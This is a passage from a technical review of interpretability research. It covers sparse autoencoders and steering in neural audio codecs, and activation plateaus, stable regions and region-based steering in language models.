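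Pitch was the easiest property to read, with 75 to 87 percent accuracy across all three autoencoders. Loudness reached 56 to 63 percent in EnCodec, which is quantised, but only 17 to 49 percent in the other two, and timbre ranged from 17 to 46 percent. The quantised latents were no harder to read than the continuous ones. But the three autoencoders differ in much more than quantisation, so this is weak evidence that discreteness is harmless and no evidence that it helps. Paek and colleagues report no probes on the original latents, so it is unclear whether the SAE made anything easier to read.

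WavTokenizer's SAEs were by far the sparsest, with 99.3 to 99.9 percent of features inactive. Paek and colleagues take this as a sign that WavTokenizer's codes already separate different properties of the sound. But the SAEs may simply have memorised the latents. WavTokenizer uses one codebook, so its latents are a limited set of points, and an SAE can give each point a few features of its own. The rescaling makes this easier because a feature that is active alone always gets the same weight, as in a codebook.

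Paek and colleagues changed sounds by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the SAE activations and decoding the result. In an EnCodec example with a chord, increasing the multiple from 1 to 30 moved the chosen property (pitch, loudness or brightness) towards the target and left the other two largely unchanged. Yao and colleagues showed that probe weights are not generally the right steering direction. The weights worked in Paek and colleagues' examples, but the paper gives no success rate.

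### Accent: which features are active and how strongly

In *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs preserve information about a speaker's accent, and in what form. They averaged each recording's quantised latents from EnCodec, DAC, Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, and trained TopK SAEs on the averages. The dictionaries had 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as many vectors as the latent had dimensions, and k was 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of the number of dimensions. They then used a linear classifier to distinguish American from British speakers.

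They trained it on the full activations, on the support alone (every active feature set to 1), and on the magnitudes alone, sorted from largest to smallest so that nothing showed which feature each came from. The table gives macro-F1, an average of the scores for the two accents, with the smallest k and a dictionary ten times the number of dimensions:

| Codec | Averaged latent | Full SAE activations | Support only | Magnitudes only |
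|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbps | 80.2 | 59.8 | 41.3 | 54.6 |
| DAC | 79.7 | 76.4 | 69.9 | 75.0 |
| Mimi | 88.8 | 81.1 | 80.2 | 64.1 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 92.4 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 68.8 |

In Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which learn partly by imitating speech models, the support (the set of active features) contained nearly all the accent information that the SAE kept. In DAC and EnCodec, which learn only to reconstruct sound, feature magnitudes did better than the support. Wang and colleagues conclude that Mimi and SpeechTokenizer encode accent mainly in which features are active, while DAC and EnCodec encode it mainly in how strongly features are active.

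The conclusion is better supported for Mimi and SpeechTokenizer than for EnCodec and DAC. About 70 percent of the test recordings are American, so a classifier that always predicts "American" scores 41.1. EnCodec's support-only score is almost the same, at 41.3, but rises to 61.0 with a dictionary half the size. The low score therefore seems to reflect a classifier that failed to train more than a property of EnCodec. EnCodec's SAE also had only seven active features, compared with 52 for DAC and SpeechTokenizer, because the number of active features, k, depends on the number of dimensions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may put EnCodec at a disadvantage.

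DAC's result is also odd because a sorted list of magnitudes, which doesn't identify any features, predicted accent almost as well as the full activations. Such a list can reflect only overall properties of the vector, such as its length or how evenly the activation is spread across features. The recordings come from 11 datasets, and if British and American speakers are unevenly spread among them, differences in loudness or background noise could reveal the accent. The study has no control for this.

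For every codec, increasing k, the number of active features, closed most of the gap in accent classification between the SAE activations and the averaged latent. In a second task, separating American speakers from those of neither American nor British background, SpeechTokenizer's SAE activations sometimes did slightly better than the latent. Because the inputs were averages, these results provide little evidence about how an SAE handles individual codes.

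### Steering age, gender and accent

In a second study with the same main title, subtitled *Exploration Toward Age, Gender, and Accent Steering*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on single frames. They added a fifth codec, the Qwen3-TTS tokenizer. Each SAE had ten times as many features as its input had dimensions, and k, the number of active features, was a tenth of the number of dimensions. EnCodec's SAE had 1,280 features with 13 active, and Mimi's had 5,120 with 52 active.

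For each pair of groups, such as women and men, the experiment used the 30 features that best marked each group. When one of these features was active in a frame, its value was set to α if it marked the target group and to −α if it marked the speaker's own group. The SAE's decoder converted the edited features back into a latent, which the codec's decoder converted into speech. Separate classifiers then predicted the speaker's gender, age and accent.

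Steering worked best on gender. In all five codecs, the classifier's probability that a female speaker was female fell sharply, approaching zero as α rose to 20. Steering male speakers towards female was nearly complete in Mimi, SpeechTokenizer and Qwen3 but weaker in DAC and EnCodec. Steering made old speakers sound younger in every codec, but it was unreliable at making young speakers sound older. It did this best in SpeechTokenizer, where the average predicted age of young adults rose from about 33 to 52. In EnCodec, steering never made them sound older. American and British accents shifted in both directions, but steering American speakers towards a South Asian accent had little effect. A larger α often strengthened the change, though in several cases the effect levelled off or reversed.

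Much of the effect appeared at α = 0, which only switches off the selected features of both groups. A good part of these shifts may therefore come from removing information about the speaker rather than from adding the target trait.

Steering 30 random features in Mimi had less effect on all the traits, and almost none on gender. This control is weaker than it looks, because of how the selection works. If r₁ and r₂ are how often a feature is active in the two groups, its score is

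(r₁ − r₂) / (r₁ + r₂ + 100m)

where m is the median of r₁ + r₂ over features. Suppose m is 1. A feature active twice in one group and never in the other scores 0.02, while one active 60 times in one group and 40 times in the other scores 0.10. The method thus favours common features, even those with only a mild preference for one group. A typical Mimi feature is active in about 1 percent of frames, so 30 random ones change fewer than one feature per frame on average, and the selected ones probably change many more. Random features that are equally common would make a fairer comparison.

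The edits also lowered predicted sound quality and generally caused a speech recogniser to make more errors. Wang and colleagues infer that the selected features mix speaker traits with other information. That is likely, but the decoder may also contribute. The edited latents go to the decoder without being quantised again, so they are no longer sums of codes. A decoder trained only on sums of codes, such as EnCodec's, may handle them badly. Quantising the edited latents before decoding would show how much of the damage comes from this. Swapping whole codes, as Paissan and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

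### Before and after the quantiser

None of the three SAE studies compares the same codec's latents before and after quantisation, which would be the cleanest test of whether discreteness affects SAEs. Both studies by Wang and colleagues use only quantised latents, and Paek and colleagues compare different autoencoders.

The nearest thing to a test of whether discreteness harms SAEs is the accent study's comparison of EnCodec at three bitrates. At 1.5 kilobits per second, each latent is a sum of two codes. At 12, it is a sum of 16, which is much closer to the encoder's original output. The averaged latents were about equally informative at all three bitrates, with F1 scores of 80 to 81. With the smallest k, the SAE lost 7 to 10 points at 1.5 kilobits per second, 16 to 20 at 6, and 16 to 23 at 12. It therefore lost least under the coarsest quantisation, where it would be expected to lose most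 if discreteness were the problem. Wang and colleagues suggest that sums of fewer codes are easier to decompose.

Vigneaux and Cole (2026), in *Probing neural audio codecs for distinctions among English nuclear tunes*, tested whether the Mimi codec preserves the melody at the end of a phrase, which in English helps distinguish questions from statements. Using 4,656 recordings covering eight melodies, they compared linear probes trained on the unquantised latents with probes trained on the codes from each codebook separately. They averaged the inputs over the last word, with weights that could favour its beginning or end.

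Probes on the unquantised latents always did at least as well as probes on any single codebook. The best linear probes identified the melody 31 percent of the time, compared with about 13 percent for guessing, and told rising from falling melodies far more reliably. Some advantage for the unquantised latents is unsurprising, since the quantiser computes the codes from them and can't add information. The comparison also favours them because Vigneaux and Cole chose the probes' settings on the unquantised latents and reused them for the codes, and because they tested each codebook alone, not the sum that the decoder receives. The gap therefore reflects both quantisation and the omission of seven of the eight codebooks.

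*CoDiCodec* (Pasini, Lattner and Fazekas, 2025) would suit the missing SAE experiment. This music autoencoder rounds each latent coordinate to one of 11 levels, but its training skipped the rounding at random three quarters of the time, so its decoder can handle both rounded and continuous latents. The continuous latents gave somewhat better reconstructions. When Pasini and colleagues trained the model with rounding always on, the values before rounding gathered near the 11 levels, so even the "continuous" latents in an ordinary codec may be clustered. Skipping the rounding spread them out much more evenly. Training the same SAE on each version would show what rounding alone does to the features, and steering could be tested on both without giving the decoder an unfamiliar kind of input.

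## Whether feature directions still work when activations fall into regions

Language models have no quantiser between their layers, so their activations aren't restricted to a finite set of values. But the activations may still cluster, and the output may change in steps as an activation moves through the space. Either could make feature directions work less well. Most of the experiments below concern the residual stream, to which each layer adds its output. They are evidence about how well the tools work with clustered representations and stepwise responses, but not about autoencoder latents themselves.

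### Plateaus around real activations

Stefan Heimersheim (2024), in *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions*, took activations from an early layer of GPT-2 small, rotated them in random directions without changing their length, and measured how much the model's next-word probabilities changed. They barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. When he started from random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the probabilities began to change immediately. He suspects that the plateaus around real activations are a form of error correction, because superposition produces faint false signals of absent features that the model has to suppress. He also warns that the explanation may be trivial, since rotated activations are unlike anything the model normally processes.

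Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another. They recorded the activation at the last word of prompts A and B after the first layer, then ran the rest of the model on prompt A with a mixture in place of its own activation:

h(α) = A + α(B − A)

Janiak and colleagues measured how far the last layer's output had moved from its value for prompt A at 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For many pairs of prompts, the output hardly moved at first, then jumped within a narrow interval of α and levelled off near its value for prompt B. They call the flat parts of this state-like response stable regions.

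They repeated the experiment with 1,000 pairs of unrelated book excerpts on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. In untrained models the curve was almost straight, and it steepened as training went on. In two-dimensional slices through three real activations, the output varied smoothly at first, but during training it formed patches of nearly constant output with sharp borders.

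It is less clear whether the regions correspond to meanings. The curves were nearly straight for three pairs of similar prompts and jumped for three pairs of dissimilar ones. But the researchers chose the pairs by hand, and counted the endings "call her" and "call him" as dissimilar but "pages of" and "pages in" as similar. They also divided each curve by its final value, which hides the total change in output. A straight curve could mean that both prompts lie in one region, as the researchers suggest, or that the path between them covers only a short stretch of a wide border. They report that a larger analysis supports the link with meaning, though the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

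### From polytopes to plateaus

The model's on/off neurons are an obvious candidate for the source of the regions. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022) starts from the ReLU neuron, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes on positive ones unchanged. Each neuron divides the activation space in two along a surface that is flat, at least within the first layer. Together, the neurons divide the space into an enormous number of polytopes, which are regions with flat sides. The same neurons are on throughout a polytope, so the network computes a single linear function plus a constant there.

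Crossing from one polytope to the next changes the slope of the output but doesn't make the output jump. For example, the function

f(x) = 10·ReLU(x − 0.45) − 10·ReLU(x − 0.55)

is 0 up to x = 0.45, climbs to 1 at x = 0.55 and stays there. It has three polytopes, and the middle one is the steep border between two plateaus. Most neurons in a large network change the slope only slightly when they switch, so one plateau can contain a great many polytopes. Janiak and colleagues counted the gating units (roughly the equivalent of ReLU neurons) in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B that had different signs at the two ends of an interpolation. There were hundreds or thousands, although the output usually seemed to cross only one border. Stable regions therefore look much larger than polytopes, but nobody has measured their size directly.

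Black and colleagues propose treating a group of neighbouring polytopes as a feature. They clustered activations from GPT-2 and an image classifier, and most of the clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as DNA sequences or a type of animal. This is weak evidence that features are regions, because any reasonably smooth network treats nearby activations alike. They also used non-negative matrix factorisation to find directions in the same activations. Most of these had one meaning too, so directions were evidently still useful in a space divided into polytopes.

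Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks. When they held the output of these blocks constant during an interpolation, the plateaus disappeared. Holding the attention blocks constant made little difference, and a version of the model without layer normalisation had nearly the same plateaus. Neurons switched on and off more densely at the plateaus' borders than elsewhere. Interpolations between some pairs of prompts showed no plateaus.

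They also found that the borders get sharper with each layer between the change and the measurement. A simple calculation shows how this could happen without a sharp step in any single layer. Let x be an activation's position between prompt A at 0 and prompt B at 1, and suppose each layer replaces x with 3x² − 2x³, a gentle S-curve. After one layer, 0.4 becomes 0.35, and after five it becomes 0.03. By symmetry, 0.6 becomes 0.97 after five layers. Activations spread evenly over the early layer would end up in two clumps in later layers, so a steep border there doesn't imply a gap in the activations that a researcher steers.

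### What a steep border does to a steering vector

Suppose the border is the flat surface w·h = b, and a researcher steers by adding αd to an activation h on its lower side. If w·d is positive, the activation reaches the border at

α = (b − w·h) / (w·d)

Steering does almost nothing below this strength and changes the output completely just above it. A quantiser has a similar threshold, except that its border has no width. The threshold depends on h, so it differs between prompts. If three prompts lie at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the border and d points straight at it, a strength of 0.5 switches none, 1.5 switches one, 2.5 switches two and 3.5 switches all three. The average response over many prompts therefore rises gradually, even though each prompt responds in a step. A researcher who tried only 0.5 would wrongly conclude that the direction was useless.

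A step-like response to steering can also be mistaken for evidence of regions, because a model without regions can produce one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyses a simplified model with a linear decoder followed by a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. It proves that the probability of the target concept follows an S-shaped curve as the steering strength α grows. For example, suppose the model chooses between a happy word and a neutral one, the happy word's score starts 5 lower, and each unit of steering closes the gap by 1. The probability of the happy word is then 0.7 percent without steering, 5 percent at a strength of 2, 50 percent at 5 and 95 percent at 8.

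Sampling makes the start of this curve look even flatter. When happy words have a probability of 0.7 percent, a batch of 32 samples contains none about four times out of five. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also found mostly S-shaped curves in their experiments on real language models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a strength at which behaviour flips, a sweet spot and a point of collapse. Such thresholds alone are not evidence of regions. Janiak and colleagues measured the last layer's output before the softmax, so the softmax and sampling cannot explain their plateaus.

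The straight path may cause the jump. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions about days of the week and averaged the activations for each answer. They moved the activation from one day's average to another's by two routes. Probability jumped between non-adjacent days along a straight line, but passed smoothly from each day to the next along a curve fitted through the averages. Both routes used the same model and end points, so these jumps came from leaving the manifold. Janiak and colleagues also used straight lines, so some of their borders could have the same cause.

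### Directions that still matter on a plateau

A plateau could make directions pointless if it were equally wide on all sides, because then only the size of a change would matter. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in models from six families. They found plateaus in all of them, including Gemma-2-9B, although Janiak and colleagues had named Gemma as an exception. They then compared pairs of directions with mixtures of the two. If x and y are the distances moved along each direction, scaled so that either one alone reaches the edge of the plateau at 1, the edge roughly follows

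xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

With p = 2 this is part of a circle, and a mixture reaches the edge as soon as a pure direction does. With a larger p the edge bulges outwards, and an even mixture has to travel 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B, with the extra distance calculated from the mean p:

| Type of direction | Mean p | Extra distance for an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means for a concept | 2.42 | 6% |
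| SAE features | 2.28 | 4% |
| Directions optimised to change later layers most | 2.21 | 3% |
| Differences between unrelated activations | 2.05 | 1% |
| Random | 2.03 | 1% |

The model is therefore slightly more sensitive to a concept's direction than to a blend of two concepts. For differences in means, this effect held in all six models and at several layers, and it faded as the researchers rotated the directions away from the concepts. The fourth row is a control using directions that share the general statistics of real activations. This control matters because Heimersheim had come to doubt an earlier result about sensitive directions, much of which might have reflected a poor baseline.

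Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that p would be higher for the model's true features, which their directions only approximate. They also concede that the plateaus may have nothing to do with error correction, since the model might just be pulling stray activations back towards a manifold. Even so, a model can have both a stepwise response and meaningful directions. The plateaus also aren't perfectly flat. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) found that gradients approximate the effects of realistic changes well, even though they describe only tiny ones.

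### A centre and the variation around it

If location matters as well as direction, a tool could describe both. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, do this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It divides the space into K overlapping regions and describes an activation in region k as

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

Here μₖ is the region's centre, and the columns of Wₖ are a few directions along which activations in that region tend to vary. The vector z gives an activation's position along these directions. Training adjusts the centres and directions to make the observed activations as probable as possible, without labels. For a new activation, the mixture gives the probability that it belongs to each region.

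The researchers trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and ten local directions per region, on two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. One region in Llama covers genres of film and fiction. Its centre makes words such as "thriller" and "comedy" more likely, while separate local directions shift the output towards fantasy, television and spy stories. Other regions are narrow, and one covers just the word "National" in different contexts.

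The local directions account for much of the mixtures' accuracy. Replacing each activation with the nearest centre from k-means, which has no local directions, gave a squared error 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as the mixtures' error. In Shafran and colleagues' figures, the largest mixture has a lower error than the SAEs in two of the four layers, although they describe SAEs as more accurate throughout.

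### Moving towards a centre or adding a direction

A steering vector shifts every activation by the same amount. To steer with a region, Shafran and colleagues instead move the activation part of the way to its centre:

x′ = (1 − α)x + αμ

This equals x + α(μ − x), so it still adds a vector to x, but that vector depends on x. Janiak and colleagues interpolate in the same way, with another prompt's activation as the centre μ.

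Suppose the target region is a disc of radius 2 around μ = (4, 1), and the average of all other activations is (0, 0). The difference in means is then d = (4, 1). Take an activation at x = (0, 3):

| α | Moving towards the centre | Distance from μ | Adding αd | Distance from μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 3) | 4.47 | (0, 3) | 4.47 |
| 0.25 | (1, 2.5) | 3.35 | (1, 3.25) | 3.75 |
| 0.5 | (2, 2) | 2.24 | (2, 3.5) | 3.20 |
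| 0.75 | (3, 1.5) | 1.12 | (3, 3.75) | 2.93 |
| 1 | (4, 1) | 0 | (4, 4) | 3.00 |

Moving the activation towards the centre brings it into the disc at α = 0.55. Adding d doesn't bring it into the disc at any strength, because the resulting line comes no closer than 2.9 to the centre. From (0, 0), the two methods follow the same path. A fixed direction works well for activations near the average it was computed from, and less well for those off to one side.

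Moving activations towards the centre erases differences between inputs. A second activation at (0, 5) starts 2 away from the first. After both move halfway to the centre, they are 1 apart, and at α = 1 they are identical, so the activation no longer indicates which prompt produced it. Adding d to both always keeps them 2 apart. In the example, the second coordinate might describe the topic of the sentence, which a researcher would usually want to keep.

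### Where regions help with localisation

Shafran and colleagues first tested localisation, which means finding the part of an activation that encodes a particular fact. A researcher replaces that part with the corresponding part from another input and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Three tasks concern the continent, country and language associated with an entity. The fourth, MCQA, concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The main comparison was with Desiderata-Based Masking (DBM), a strong method that learns from labelled examples which coordinates to select. DAS, the best supervised method, learns a suitable subspace instead. The scores are accuracies in percent:

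| Model and task | SAE | MFA | DBM | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, MCQA | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama, MCQA | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

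MFA outperformed DBM in five of the eight cases and SAEs in all eight, though DAS did better than MFA in six. For this test, the researchers trained new mixtures with 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's own training data, rather than using the large ones described above, and used labels to choose among their components. The SAEs didn't have the advantage of training on the benchmark.

The five wins over DBM also don't depend on regions. They all come from the continent, country and language tasks, where a control with a single factor analyser covering the whole space scored as well as the mixture. On MCQA, the single analyser reached only about 35 percent with either model, so dividing the space into regions clearly helped. But allowing only centres there cut accuracy on Gemma from 80 to 39 percent. The benchmark's best evidence for regions therefore comes from a task that also needs smooth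 variation within them, and DBM still did better on that task.

### Steering with centres and with SAE features

The steering test used the large mixtures. The researchers steered the models with 250 randomly chosen region centres or SAE features per layer while the models continued the words "I think that". GPT-4o-mini rated how well the text matched the intended concept and how fluent it was. The researchers tried each centre or feature at about 15 steering strengths and kept its best combined score.

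On Gemma, the median score for centres was roughly double that for SAE features. On Llama it was about a third higher overall, but centres did not improve on SAE features at layer 8. Centres also did better than differences in means in most settings. Using 32,000 regions instead of 1,000 did not consistently improve scores. Prompting the model with the concept worked better than any of the unsupervised methods, as did ReFT-r1, which learns steering directions from labelled data.

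The gain came from stronger concepts, while fluency was slightly lower on average. In Gemma, centres scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, while SAE features scored 0.97 and 1.00 in the two layers. Loss of information about the prompt, as in the two-dimensional example, may partly explain the lower fluency.

The comparison isn't entirely like for like because the judge scored each method on its own concepts, and a region about films may be easier to express in a short text than an SAE feature for a particular grammatical pattern. A smaller experiment on Gemma helps because it applied both kinds of steering to each method. Moving towards a centre scored 0.24 on average, and adding the centre as a vector scored 0.12. For SAE features, adding scored 0.20 and moving towards the feature vector scored 0.18. Centres therefore scored higher than SAE features only when steering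 moved activations towards them. But a raw centre includes whatever all activations have in common, so subtracting the overall average from the centre before adding it would have been a fairer test of the centre as a direction.

### Regions without gaps

These results are good evidence that an activation's location matters for steering. They don't show that the space is discrete, because a mixture of factor analysers can also divide a smooth manifold into regions. For example, the circle traced by a clock hand has no gaps, but a mixture can cover it with eight regions of 45° each. The centres alone leave 5 percent of the variance unexplained, and giving each region one local direction, along the circle, reduces this to 0.05 percent. A researcher could steer to any of the eight centres, though none of them would be a discrete state of the model.

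Some of the findings look more like this kind of tiling than like separate clusters. Of 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, 61 percent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours. For example, several neighbouring regions covered different emotions. The reconstruction error for layer 6 of Gemma also kept falling as the number of regions grew, from 1.10 with 1,000 regions to 0.90 with 8,000 and 0.80 with 32,000. If the activations formed a fixed number of tight clusters, the error should level off once each cluster had its own region. Clusters within clusters could also produce this pattern, so it doesn't rule out discreteness.

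The steering scores can't settle the question because they include only the best strength for each centre, which doesn't show whether the text changed gradually or suddenly as the strength increased. A better test would move activations in small steps between two neighbouring centres, once in a straight line and once through real activations that lie between them, and measure the last layer's output. A jump in the output on both routes would suggest a border in the model. If the output jumped only on the straight route, the cause would probably be that the line leaves the manifold, as with the days of the week.
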